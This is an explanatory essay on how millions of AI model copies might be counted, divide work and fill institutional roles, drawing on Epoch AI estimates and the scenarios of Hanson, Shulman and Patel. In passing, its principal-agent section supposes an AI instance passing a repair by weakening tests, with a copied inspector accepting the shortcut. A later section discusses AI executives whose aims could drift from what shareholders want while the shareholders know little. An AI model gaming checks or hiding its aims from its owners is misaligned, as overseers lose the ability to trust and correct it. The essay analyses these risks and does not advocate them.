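# How a large population of AI copies would divide work and fill institutional roles

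## What a population of AI copies is, and how large it could be

A population of AI copies is a large number of running processes of one trained AI model, all at work at the same time. The best-known description of one comes from Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. Amodei called it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). The idea is older than that. The economist Robin Hanson had already worked out an economy of emulations (hypothetical software copies of particular human brains), and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has since described a whole firm made of copies. Amodei stipulates the following:

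- The model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.
- It has no body, but it can operate tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its developer can turn the computing resources that trained it over to running millions of instances. Amodei matched this number to the computing clusters projected for about 2027.
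- Each instance takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world, or other software, may respond too slowly for it to keep that up.
- The instances can work separately on unrelated tasks, or all together "in the same way humans would collaborate".
- Some groups of them might have extra training for particular tasks.

Humans collaborate through firms, markets, committees and armies, which divide work by very different rules, and Amodei does not choose among them. His description therefore leaves open who would get which task and who would set the priorities, and critics have noticed this gap. It is easier to say how large the population could be, because that depends mostly on hardware.

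### What the copies share

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted and that hold the model's skills. An instance is one running process of the model. Its context is the text and data it is currently processing: its instructions, the documents it has opened, and everything it has written so far in the session.

"Copy" is a slightly misleading word, since many instances share a single model held in the hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives an example in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). It considers Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips. The weights fill 500 gigabytes, and the rack reads them once for a whole batch of users. Each further user adds a cache of intermediate results for that user's own context, which takes around 265 megabytes for some 8,500 tokens. (A token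 is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of a word.) Hundreds of instances therefore share one set of weights, and each instance's cache is less than a thousandth the size of those weights.

Two instances with the same weights and the same context will behave almost alike, apart from the randomness in how models pick their words. Instances with different contexts have different information. What one instance works out reaches the others only if it sends them text, it leaves notes in a file they can open, or the developer trains the lesson into the weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, changes the weights, so a group of instances tuned for legal work would run on a variant of the model and have somewhat different skills from the rest, even before reading anything.

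### How an instance differs from a human worker

Every human lawyer has to go through law school, but an AI developer pays to train a model once and can then run a million instances with the same skills. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that the developer still has to recover the cost of training and experiments from its profit margins on running the model. But each additional trained worker costs only the hardware time.

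An instance can work only for a limited time before its context fills. The largest contexts on offer in spring 2026 held about a million tokens, and an instance writing 35 tokens per second would fill one in eight hours, or sooner if it also read anything. After that, it must continue from a summary, or a fresh instance must take over from its notes. But an operator can pause an instance mid-task, or save its context and start ten more from the same point, which no employer can do with a person.

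Present systems fall short of Amodei's speed figures, at least when they write. Epoch AI's newsletter estimates that humans think at around 380 words per minute, or a little over 8 tokens per second. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that leading models produced 30 to 60 tokens per second, roughly four to seven times human speed. Models read faster than they write, because the hardware processes all the tokens of a document in parallel.

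A population of copies may still have conflicts of interest, even though an instance draws no wage and has no career to protect. Instances of one model may work for different people, such as a buyer and a seller, under conflicting instructions. Developers also do not write a model's aims into it line by line. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a survey of AI agents in markets and firms, stresses that machine learning leaves the goals and behaviour of today's agents opaque, and that what an agent does can therefore differ from what economic theory predicts.

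### The population arithmetic

The number of instances that can run at once is the tokens per second that the available chips can generate, divided by the tokens per second that each instance generates. Multiplying that number by how many times faster than a person each instance works, and by the ratio of their working hours, gives the equivalent number of full-time human workers. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40, so an instance that never stops works about 4.2 times as many hours as a full-time worker.

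For the first number, Epoch AI calculated how fast Kimi K2.6 could run on the 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips that existed at the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. It corrected the theoretical figures against 111 real runs of a closely related model. With 25,000 tokens of input per request, which is typical of coding agents, the chips could produce 6 billion output tokens per second in total. Epoch AI also assumed that users would not accept fewer than 35 tokens per second each.

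Six billion divided by 35 gives about 170 million instances. That is 50 per chip, close to the 57.5 simultaneous coding agents per GB300 chip that NVIDIA reports on an independent benchmark (an older H200 chip ran 1.4). Each instance works at about four times the speed of human thought and for 4.2 times as many hours as a full-time worker, so together they do the work of about 3 billion such workers.

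The problem with this figure is that it assumes a token from the model is equivalent to a token of human thought. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) offers a way to check that assumption. A person thinks at a rate of about 240,000 tokens per eight-hour day. On software tasks that take a human programmer an hour, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, or 800,000 to 8 million for a day's work. Replacing the 240,000 with that range reduces the estimate from 3 billion workers to between 90 and 900 million.

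The table repeats the calculation for all three context lengths in Epoch AI's capacity estimate, assuming the chips run around the clock and do nothing else.

| Input per request (tokens) | Capacity (output tokens per second) | Instances at 35 tokens per second | Human equivalents, 240,000 tokens per workday | Human equivalents, 800,000 tokens per workday | Human equivalents, 8 million tokens per workday |
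|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 10 billion | 3 billion | 300 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 3 billion | 900 million | 90 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 250 million | 76 million | 8 million |

Longer reasoning shrinks the population in two ways. An instance that thinks for longer spends more tokens on each task, which moves the answer to the right in the table. It also builds up a longer context, which moves the answer down because the hardware has to reread the instance's whole cache for every new token, and the initial processing of a long input takes more computation. The same chips amount to 10 billion workers in one corner of the table and 8 million in the other. Any single number for the AI population comes from one cell, and people who quote such a number usually don't say which cell they used.

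The number of human equivalents does not depend on the assumed speed of 35 tokens per second. If each instance ran twice as fast, the same chips could run half as many and do the same total work. Amodei's "millions" of instances therefore trade off against his "10 to 100 times human speed". At ten times the speed of human thought, 6 billion tokens per second would support about 70 million instances, and at a hundred times about 7 million. On real hardware, the number of fast instances would be somewhat lower. Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark behind NVIDIA's figures, notes that running more agents at once raises a system's total output but slows each agent down, so running fewer, faster instances reduces the total. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, is at the fast end, with about a million copies thinking at 50 times human speed on 6% of one leading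 company's computing power by the end of 2027. The choice of speed affects how a population would organise itself, since each of 7 million fast workers would have far fewer colleagues to coordinate with than each of 170 million slow ones.

### Other estimates, and whose population it is

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, look further ahead by projecting the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, from 2025 through 2027. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the resulting count as 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable models. (The top of that range matches the 170 million above by coincidence, since this estimate covers more chips and more demanding models.) Running nonstop, these agents would work as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared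 with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. Li and Bye adjust for hours but not for speed or quality of work. On the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. They also warn that data centre construction could delay the chips, and that demand may not grow fast enough to employ all the agents.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a March 2026 blog post, gives a much lower figure of 6.8 million "AI workers" worldwide. One of its three methods starts from AI providers' revenue, about $90 billion a year at the time, and estimates how many digital employees that money would pay for. It assumes each works a 40-hour week and produces 57.6 million output tokens a month. This is closer to a count of the agents customers were hiring than of the agents the chips could run, so the two numbers can be far apart without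 contradicting each other.

Estimates of how many copies could run go out of date quickly. Li's Epoch AI data note, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents had grown much faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6 times. *Counting AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats an older estimate that 300,000 copies of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, could run in parallel. Some early calculations divided the available computing power by that of a human brain, which nobody knows precisely. Epoch AI tried this on OpenAI's hardware in 2025 and got about 100,000 workers. Its own method, which compares tokens, gave a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

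Those 7 million would belong to a single company, as Amodei's country requires, but the global totals do not describe one population. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025 and that Anthropic probably had over a million. Together with xAI, they used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing that year. A developer would also need some of its hardware for work other than running instances. Inference Magazine argues that a company trying to improve its AI would want its large training cluster for further training and experiments, not for running millions of instances of the digital researcher it had trained there, as is commonly assumed. Most of what the cloud providers are building will serve paying customers.

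Even so, "millions of instances" looks like the part of Amodei's description most likely to be right, because a large developer can probably run that many already, at a few times human speed. Counting chips can't show whether each instance is a genius.

### Three ideas from economics

Knowing how many copies there are is not enough to predict how they would divide the work. Most attempts to predict this use three ideas that economists developed for people.

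A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less of other output than others would by doing it. Suppose that in an hour an instance can check 20 invoices or fix 10 bugs, while a person can check 6 invoices or fix 1 bug. The instance is better at both, but it gives up half a bug fix for each invoice it checks, while the person gives up only a sixth of one, so the two get more done if the person takes the invoices. This works only while instances are scarce, so that the computing capacity has an opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of it. Otherwise, the firm would start another instance for the invoices. Identical instances have identical trade-offs, so none has a comparative advantage in anything until their contexts or fine-tuning differ. An instance that has already read a company's code can fix the next bug in it with the least work, because any other would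 have to read the code first.

Transaction costs are the time and resources spent finding a partner, agreeing terms and enforcing them. Suppose an instance needs a table of figures tidied up, a job of 3,000 tokens. A second instance is equally skilled and would do the job for free, but writing the brief would take 1,500 tokens and checking the result another 2,000. Since that adds up to 3,500 tokens, the first instance does better to tidy the table itself, unless the job is urgent.

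The principal–agent problem is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to pursue your aims rather than their own. A firm, the principal, might ask an AI instance, its agent, to repair a program, and judge the repair by whether the program passes its tests. The instance can satisfy the firm by fixing the program or by weakening the tests. With a human programmer, the firm might rely on reputation or the threat of dismissal, but these have little effect on an instance that will stop running that afternoon. The firm could assign a second instance to inspect the work at little cost, but the inspector runs on the same weights and may accept the same shortcut.

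## Scenarios of firms and economies made of copies

Three writers have described in some detail how copies might organise themselves. Robin Hanson describes an economy in which copies compete for jobs. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, argues that groups of copies would come to act almost like single organisms. Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company that one mind runs at every level. They agree that copies would be cheap to make, but disagree about what goals the copies would have and how much of what they learn they could share with each other.

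### Hanson's economy of emulations

Hanson sketched his argument in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and gave it a whole book in *The Age of Em* (2016). To make an emulation, or "em", engineers would scan one person's brain in fine detail and run a model of it on a computer. The book has four main premises:

1. Engineers can emulate brains, copy the emulations at little cost, and run them faster or slower, with the hardware bill proportional to speed.
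2. Nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them beyond a limited set of tweaks, so ems keep human habits and feelings.
3. Other AI software is less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, so employers want em labour.
4. Markets are competitive, and governments regulate them lightly.

An employer who can copy any worker will copy the best one available. Hanson therefore expects most wages to go to copies of about 1,000 people. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he said most ems would be copies of "the best few hundred humans".

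Wages then fall. As long as a copy earns more than its hardware costs, somebody can profit by making another, and each extra copy pushes the wage down. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for a job settles at the cost of running one em, plus the cost of training an em for that job divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for it. If training costs $10 million and there are 100,000 copies, each copy has to recover only $100 over its career, so hardware makes up most of the wage. The extra for competition matters because the owner of the only em trained for a job could charge a monopoly price. The book puts almost all wages within about four times the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities.

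The economist Bryan Caplan, who disagrees with much of the book, accepts this part. He wrote on Econlib that the Malthusian model, in which population growth holds wages near subsistence, has failed for centuries for biological humans but "finally comes into its own" once people can copy minds like software. The wage argument doesn't depend on scanning brains, so it also applies to AI models, but it does require plentiful hardware. When chips are scarce, their owners can raise the rent until it takes up a copy's whole wage, and copies are then not cheap to hire.

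Hanson expects short-lived copies, which he calls spurs, to do most of the work. A spur starts at the beginning of a working day and either ends or retires to a slower speed by the end of it. Many of its tasks take about a subjective hour. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex (2016) gives the example of a surgeon. The hospital lets one em sleep for a night and saves its rested state. It starts a copy, which operates until it tires, then ends that copy and starts another from the same saved state, so no further sleep is needed. This suits surgery because the surgeon doesn't have to remember yesterday's patients.

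Hanson estimates that spurs, which are short-lived copies, cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever a spur learns is lost when it ends. Employers would therefore use spurs for short, self-contained jobs and persistent copies for jobs in which experience builds up. Operators of today's AI instances face the same trade-off, since what an instance learns can be lost when its context ends.

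All the copies of one person form what Hanson calls a clan. Ems trust their clans more than people today trust their families, or even an identical twin. A clan raises money, bears legal liability, negotiates over jobs and takes political positions on behalf of its members, and it tries to keep them from competing or arguing with each other. It may also invest in the firms that employ them, which gives the firm and the clan a reason to trust each other. Managers run faster than their staff, so each can supervise more workers, and firms grow larger than today's. Hanson suggests allocating scarce resources through combinatorial auctions, in which bidders name a price for a bundle, such as hardware and the cooling it needs. For big decisions, he suggests decision markets, in which speculators bet on the consequences of each option.

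Clans would also cause trouble, because a manager might favour copies of himself over better workers. Hanson thinks shifting coalitions of clans could dominate the politics of firms and cities and spend heavily on lobbying. Caplan doubts that such ems would exist. He argues on Econlib (2016) that employers, who choose whom to copy, would choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. Most of the detail in Hanson's book would then be roughly the opposite of what happened. The objection hardly weakens the wage argument, because docile workers accept low wages even more readily. It weakens the case for clan politics much more, because clan politics needs members who care about their own group's advantage. It also applies more strongly to AI models than to ems, since an AI developer can train for docility instead of searching for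 someone who is already docile.

### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman extended the selection argument in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations who will each accept deletion to serve the group's shared aims, and he compares it to a colony of social insects.

Some people might be willing to be deleted from the start. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. An emulated person who thought this way could regard being deleted and replaced by a copy saved the night before as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death.

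The group gains a good deal from members like these. It can save an em at its most productive moment and start every short task from that state, which Shulman thinks might multiply output severalfold. It can train thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep the best as the template for the next round and delete the rest. It can test one saved state exhaustively for loyalty, make any number of copies from it, and replace each copy before experience changes its values. A superorganism can also limit its numbers without the patents and police that ordinary ems would need, because its members would choose not to multiply. This would help a lineage that pays to improve its skills recover the cost, which it could not do if its copies multiplied until their wages fell to subsistence.

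Competition then spreads the superorganisms. Suppose an hour of hardware rents for $1.00 and an ordinary em produces $1.05 of work in that hour. If a superorganism's copies each produce $1.25, the superorganism can bid the rent up to $1.10, and the ordinary em no longer earns enough to cover it. A government could ban superorganisms, but Shulman argues that its country would soon fall behind any that allowed them, in a world where economies might double within weeks.

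Shulman also writes that copies of one saved state could staff an "ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force", with as many as one official for every other resident. Such a force could protect a liberal democratic constitution or make a dictatorship permanent. Two countries that distrusted each other could enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams with copies loyal to each side. They could regularly return the inspectors to their saved states to stop them from carrying military secrets home. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the argument from brain emulations to AI software in general.

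Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. His main point is that shared values are hard to achieve and that even copies with exactly the same values may coordinate badly. Successful species and organisations enforce loyalty in small groups, but much less of it in large ones. Resetting copies also has drawbacks. Copies that have adapted to different jobs may have no easy way to combine what they know in one mind, and the single copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than the specialist in that job. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade would deliver most of Shulman's gains more easily. For example, an em could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware.

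Hanson's reply is persuasive against a superorganism the size of a civilisation. It is weaker where contracts do not apply, because somebody has to staff the police who enforce them. He also concedes that within a trade, all the workers doing a given range of tasks might be copies of one intensely trained em, and that they would coordinate a bit better as a result.

### Patel's automated firm

*What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel, 2025) describes a company in which descendants of today's language models, rather than emulations, hold every job. It assumes these models can do basically anything a human can. Patel developed the essay with the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. His running example is Google with an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

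Patel's argument begins with ordinary workers. A firm can spread the cost of training one AI engineer over thousands of copies, so it makes sense to give that engineer more expertise than any person could acquire, such as a doctorate in every relevant field and knowledge of every system the company runs. The firm can also copy a whole team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects at once. Patel expects firms to copy whichever individuals or teams have proved most effective.

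Pichai cannot oversee 200,000 employees himself, but "AI Sundar" can have as many copies as there are chips to run them. Patel would replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers with these copies, which would write every product's strategy, review every code change and handle every negotiation. Even the company's smallest decisions would then follow a single vision.

To keep that vision informed, a central model, "mega-Sundar", absorbs what the copies learn. The copies might send it written summaries, pass on their internal numerical representations, or have their insights edited into its weights. Patel predicts "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". He adds in a footnote that firms may still prefer messages made of discrete tokens, because a narrow channel forces the sender to compress information into an insight.

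The central model also sends out distilled copies, smaller models it has trained for particular jobs. Patel expects these to differ a lot in complex skills, which take up many of a model's weights, and much less in factual knowledge, which takes up few. A model with 7 billion weights already knows more about both particle physics and plumbing than any non-expert. If human-level intelligence takes more than a trillion weights, that much general knowledge fills less than 1% of them, so removing physics from a plumbing model would save little space.

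Once a firm can copy any talent, filling a role costs only the computing it uses. Rare skills no longer command a premium, and the most expensive jobs are those in which more thinking keeps improving the results. Patel thinks it could be worthwhile for Google to spend $100 billion a year running "mega-Sundar", an AI chief executive that might simulate three years of market reactions to a takeover and then compare a thousand alternative strategies.

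Most of this depends on merging. Without it, the central model would know only what its copies report, which is Pichai's situation now. If 200,000 copies each sent the centre a daily report of 500 tokens, roughly a page, it would receive 100 million tokens a day, enough to fill a million-token context a hundred times. Somebody would have to summarise the reports, and somebody else the summaries, which would bring back much of the hierarchy that Patel hoped to remove. Hanson's doubt about combining the knowledge of specialised copies also applies here.

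Patel does not think present models can learn in the way the firm he imagines requires. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, he called their inability to keep learning on the job a "huge huge problem" in 2025 and did not expect a solution within a few years. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he still expected AIs that "copy and merge all their learnings" in the next decade or two.

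### Would one firm take over the economy?

If a firm can copy any worker it needs, it has little reason to pay another firm's markup. Patel therefore asks why the first company to automate everything wouldn't absorb the rest. He draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who explained in 1937 that firms exist because transaction costs sometimes make it cheaper to instruct an employee than to buy the same work from a supplier. In Patel's reading, firms grow as their internal transaction costs fall, and those costs would be lowest between exact copies. He concludes that firms will probably become much larger.

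That follows only if internal costs fall further than external ones. Coase's rule, as Conffab's *The Coherence Premium* summarises it, is that a firm grows until coordinating another task inside costs as much as buying it outside. Suppose adding a task costs a firm $1 for every thousand tasks it already handles, and any outside contract costs $10. The firm stops growing at 10,000 tasks. If AI halves the internal cost, the firm grows to 20,000 tasks. But if AI also halves the cost of outside contracts, to $5, the firm stops at 10,000 again.

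The internet also made communication easier, and it led some companies to outsource more. *The Coasean Singularity is nigh*, an article in the financial newsletter The Breakdown, points out that Apple, Dell and Nike became organisers of global supply chains when it grew easier to find prices and negotiate contracts. AI agents could do the same for contracts between strangers, and formal models of firm size have to weigh this effect against easier coordination within firms. It is also unclear whether head office could use the knowledge it gathers. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI can change who should have control by recording local knowledge that used to stay in people's heads and by helping whoever holds it to process more of it.

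Patel also takes a limit on firm size from *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2018 essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. Branwen starts with Coase's puzzle of why firms run on orders if markets allocate resources so well. Branwen answers that a market only selects among the offers people bring to it, and someone still has to do the thinking that produces an offer. Planners inside a firm can think quickly and in detail, but they can also be wrong for years. Profit and bankruptcy are slow and crude tests, but no firm can escape them through persuasion in the long run.

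Bankruptcy is a crude outside test because it gives a company a single bit of feedback on millions or billions of decisions, without showing which ones were to blame. Firms therefore rely on internal measures such as daily users, which arrive sooner but can mislead. Branwen compares this to an experiment in which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a population of 30 AI agents to play capture the flag. The agents learned quickly from points they earned during a match. But an agent can collect points while its team loses, so DeepMind also replaced the agents that lost matches with altered versions of those that won. An automated firm with no competitors would have only its internal measures to learn from, like agents trained on points alone.

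Branwen uses the same reasoning to explain why excellent companies don't take over the world. Evolution needs replication, variation and selection. Companies vary, and bankruptcy selects among them, but a company made of people cannot clone itself, and its spin-offs may have none of its strengths. Patel replies that a company made of software can clone itself. This should make selection between firms much faster, as long as there are many firms and they differ. That variation would disappear if a conglomerate absorbed its rivals or a successful firm filled every industry with exact copies of itself. Patel accepts the need for an outside test and does not think a single giant firm is inevitable, but he expects the balance to shift towards larger firms.

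Profit also lets the owners judge only the company as a whole. Mega-Sundar cannot use it to decide whether the copies working on maps should get more chips than those working on search. Patel raises two ways to decide this, without choosing between them. The board could spend $10 billion worth of computing on comparing one-year plans, or run a contest in which successful departments receive more capital and computing power.

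### Who allocates the work, and for whom

The table compares the scenarios on the points that matter most for dividing labour.

| | Hanson's ems | Shulman's superorganisms | Patel's firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who allocates work | Firms that hire from clans, helped by auctions | The group, which starts copies from tested saved states | A central model and its copies |
| Who sets priorities | Customers and employers, under pressure from clan coalitions | The aims that all members share | The central model, subject to profit and, on paper, to shareholders |
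| Do copies have interests of their own? | Yes, along with strong loyalty to the clan | Yes, but they put the group first | None that conflict with the firm's |
| What happens to what a copy learns | A long-lived copy keeps it, a spur loses it | The group keeps the best copies and resets the others | The central model absorbs it |

Much of the disagreement concerns the last row. Copies that live long enough to become specialists also acquire their own information and perhaps their own aims, so Hanson needs wages, contracts and clan politics to hold them together. Shulman prevents this by resetting the copies, but they then lose much of what they would have learned. Patel's copies specialise and still remain one mind, because the centre keeps absorbing what they know. If merging takes too many resources or loses too much information, a firm like his would have to use one of the other two arrangements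 or a mixture of them.

### Does copying remove the principal–agent problem?

Patel says that a company of copies has no principal–agent problem, because every employee works only towards the company's profits. Later in the essay he describes an exception he calls "the biggie", in which the problem grows between the AI executives and workers, who suddenly know everything, and the shareholders, who still know "roughly nothing".

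Even inside the firm, copies with identical values can come into conflict. If two copies of AI Sundar run different divisions and each wants its own division to grow, they will fight over the budget. To avoid this, every copy has to care about the company as a whole, and keep doing so after months of work on one division's targets. Shulman would reset the copies to make sure of this. Patel relies on merging, which is the least certain step in his argument.

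Copying doesn't help the shareholders, because every copy has the original's aims. If AI Sundar prefers growth to profit, so do all 30,000 managers copied from it. In a human company, some managers would object, resign or talk to a journalist, and the owners might learn that something was wrong. Branwen argues that owners tie executives' pay to the share price because no short list of measures captures what a chief executive does, but an AI has no obvious use for shares. The owners could still retrain or replace it, but they would need to know when to do so.

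Hanson's "safe" might help here. Two short-lived copies meet in a sealed computer, one shows the other a secret, and only a single bit comes out before both end. Shareholders could send in an auditor to read everything the company knows and answer one question, such as whether the accounts are honest. The auditor would have to be copied from someone other than the chief executive, and preferably from a different model. Patel's two remarks are therefore compatible, but together they describe a company that has replaced thousands of small conflicts of interest with one very large one.

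### Premises and forecasts

Hanson and Patel are both uncertain about their scenarios. Hanson expected his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and for at least 10% whether or not they did. Patel is "25% sure this roughly describes how firms of AGIs will actually work" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly anything a person can). That is not low for an argument with so many steps, since four independent premises with a 70% chance each have only a 24% chance of all being true.

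Developers have built highly capable AI from language models while brain emulation remains hypothetical, which contradicts one of Hanson's premises. His arguments about wages and short-lived copies do not depend on that premise, since they require only cheap copying and competition. His argument about clans assumes that copies feel about each other as human relatives do, which may not be true of language models.

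Alexander's main worry about Hanson's method is that Hanson often assumes competition will lead people to the most efficient institutions, a worry that applies to Patel as well. Hanson therefore gives his ems prediction markets, which he has spent decades promoting among humans with mixed success. Alexander compares this to the engineer John Watkins's 1900 prediction that English would drop the letters C, X and Q as inefficient. Hanson had cited Watkins as a good example, but Alexander judged only eight of Watkins's 28 predictions for the following century even somewhat correct.

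The scenarios are more useful as conditional arguments, because a reader can change one premise and see what else has to change. Without merging, Patel's firm keeps its 30,000 copied managers but loses its all-knowing chief executive. If a single developer controls the only model good enough for a job, copies can become plentiful without the price of their work falling to the cost of the hardware.

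## What these scenarios leave unspecified

Hanson, Shulman and Patel all start with cheap copies, but Hanson ends with a labour market, Shulman with a superorganism and Patel with a company with a single mind. Most of the difference comes from what else each writer assumed. That suggests an objection to every such scenario, including Amodei's: the number of copies and their level of skill do not determine what they do.

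Amodei's word "country" helps explain why these missing details matter. In 1945 the people of North and South Korea had much the same skills. Someone who knew only the size of each population and how well people could read, farm and build could not have predicted the two economies of 1990. That person would also have needed to know who owned the factories, who gave the orders and who could trade with whom.

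The number of copies doesn't settle how many separate players there are. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2026) points out in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* that market models assume the players can be counted. Software that can copy, fork and merge itself has no obvious boundaries, so a million instances might be a million players or only one.

Kulveit's broader criticism is that economists reduce the world to about ten numbers and a few equations, and that the choice of what to keep matters far more than the mathematics, which is usually right. Most models of advanced AI include the same firms, workers and consumers as today, with secure property for everyone and AI as a kind of capital. But an AI might multiply like capital, make decisions like a worker and perhaps own things itself, so classifying it as capital settles several questions about its role without examining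 them.

### Seven missing variables

Ownership matters because the owner decides what work the copies do. An instance that can find flaws in software will repair them for a bank and exploit them for a spy agency. Rivalry between owners also creates work that neither would otherwise need. Patel, interviewing Amodei in 2026, asked why China and America can't both have a country of geniuses. If they did, a good part of each AI population would presumably spend its time watching the other. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI which replaces labour will entrench those who already have power, so today's owners are a reasonable first guess at who would own the copies.

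Copies of one model may share a goal, or they may have opposed goals, as when one acts for a buyer and another for the seller. Copies with a shared goal can pool what they know and do each job once. Copies with opposed goals have reasons to hide information, check each other's claims and haggle, which can take up a lot of their time.

If instances keep their memories, they become less alike, and a population of generalists slowly becomes one of specialists. Memory also affects whether instances can rely on each other's promises. An instance that remembers a broken promise can later refuse to deal with the instance that broke it, but one that restarts every morning from the same saved state can't, so it needs a contract or a supervisor.

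The price of compute decides which jobs are worth giving to an instance. At $100 an hour, an operator might save instances for designing drugs, and at one cent an hour might have them proofread shopping lists. The price also affects what people can earn. Comparative advantage offers them little once instances are plentiful. Kulveit thinks that if AI replaced all labour as efficiently as it now replaces routine copywriting, the principle could still hold while human labour sold for a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage, or a tenth of a cent an hour if the minimum is $10. The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) reaches a related result in a formal model, where wages converge to the opportunity cost of the compute that could do the same work.

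The scenarios also leave open who would buy the output. If the buyers are people, the instances will make things like medicines, films and tax returns. Kulveit argues that if some AIs own capital and have goals of their own, their spending should count as consumption too, but standard models have no place for it because they trace all value back to human preferences. A growth forecast doesn't show what would be produced either. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* asks whether people in a world whose GDP had risen a hundredfold would have spread to the stars or could upload their brains, which can't be worked out from the GDP figure.

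How many instances can do physical work depends on their access to laboratories, machines and data. A million AI biologists with a million laboratory benches would mostly run experiments, but with only 1,000 benches, most would plan, simulate or debate whose experiment should go next.

Finally, the law determines which jobs an instance may hold. If only a doctor may sign a prescription, a hospital with 10,000 instances can still issue only as many prescriptions as its doctors can sign. Ownership also depends on the law. Kulveit observes that a property right is often a row in a database, and that it depends on a state with the power and will to enforce it. A scenario that assumes stable property therefore also assumes something about who governs.

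Seven variables with only two settings each would give 128 different populations, all with the same headcount and skill. Some combinations make little sense, such as a strict state plan in which every instance owns itself, but many remain.

### One million instances under four specifications

A million identical instances of one model would occupy 20,000 chips at 50 instances per chip. The table fills in the missing variables in four ways. All the figures that follow are invented and serve only to show how the division of labour follows from the specification.

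| | Research programme | Rental | Own budgets | State plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who instructs the instances | The developer | Thousands of customers | Each instance instructs itself | A planning ministry |
| Goals | One: a better next model | As many as there are customers | Separate, and each must pay for its own hardware | One plan, which several ministries dispute |
| Memory | A shared research log | Private to each customer | Each instance keeps its own | Central files |
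| Who uses the output | The developer | The customers | People and other instances | The state |
| Access and legal powers | Chips for experiments | Whatever the customer has | Whatever it can buy | Public records, and the power to change the law |

Suppose the developer running the research programme has another 100,000 chips for experiments, and each experiment takes 100 chips for a day. It can run 1,000 experiments a day with 1,000 instances for each, and most of the instances would have little to do. Stopping 900,000 of them would free 18,000 chips, enough for 180 more experiments a day, and still leave about 85 instances per experiment to design it, write the code, watch the run and check the result. The developer may therefore prefer a much smaller population than the one it could run. Because there are many more ideas than experiments to test them, the instances or people who rank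 the proposals have the most power.

A rental business would keep all million instances running if customers paid for them. Suppose customers want 300,000 instances for programming at up to $5 an hour, 400,000 for customer service at up to $2, and 600,000 for summaries and homework at up to $1. The price settles at $1. The customers who want programming or customer service get all the instances they asked for, and half of the demand for summaries and homework goes unmet. No one sets priorities for the population as a whole. If a thousand firms each want a report on the copper market, a thousand instances each write one, because the firms don't share with their rivals. In the research programme, a single instance would write the report and put it in the log. Some rented instances also work against each other, for example on opposite sides of a lawsuit.

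Instances with their own budgets have no reason to trade at first, because they are all equally good at everything, but chance soon makes some of them better at particular tasks. Suppose a tax return takes an hour, including 40 minutes to read the tax code. The instance that happens to receive the first order can do the next return in 20 minutes, so it can undercut every newcomer and becomes a tax specialist. Other instances then find work as brokers, lenders and credit checkers, which would hardly be needed if a single owner held all the budgets. This market depends on instances keeping their memories. If the operator wiped every instance each night, there would be no specialists by morning, and no instance would lend to a borrower that was about to forget the debt. The market also depends on who may copy whom. A tax specialist that could start 10,000 copies of itself would take all the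 tax work, and the copies would need a legal status as its employees, its property or its competitors.

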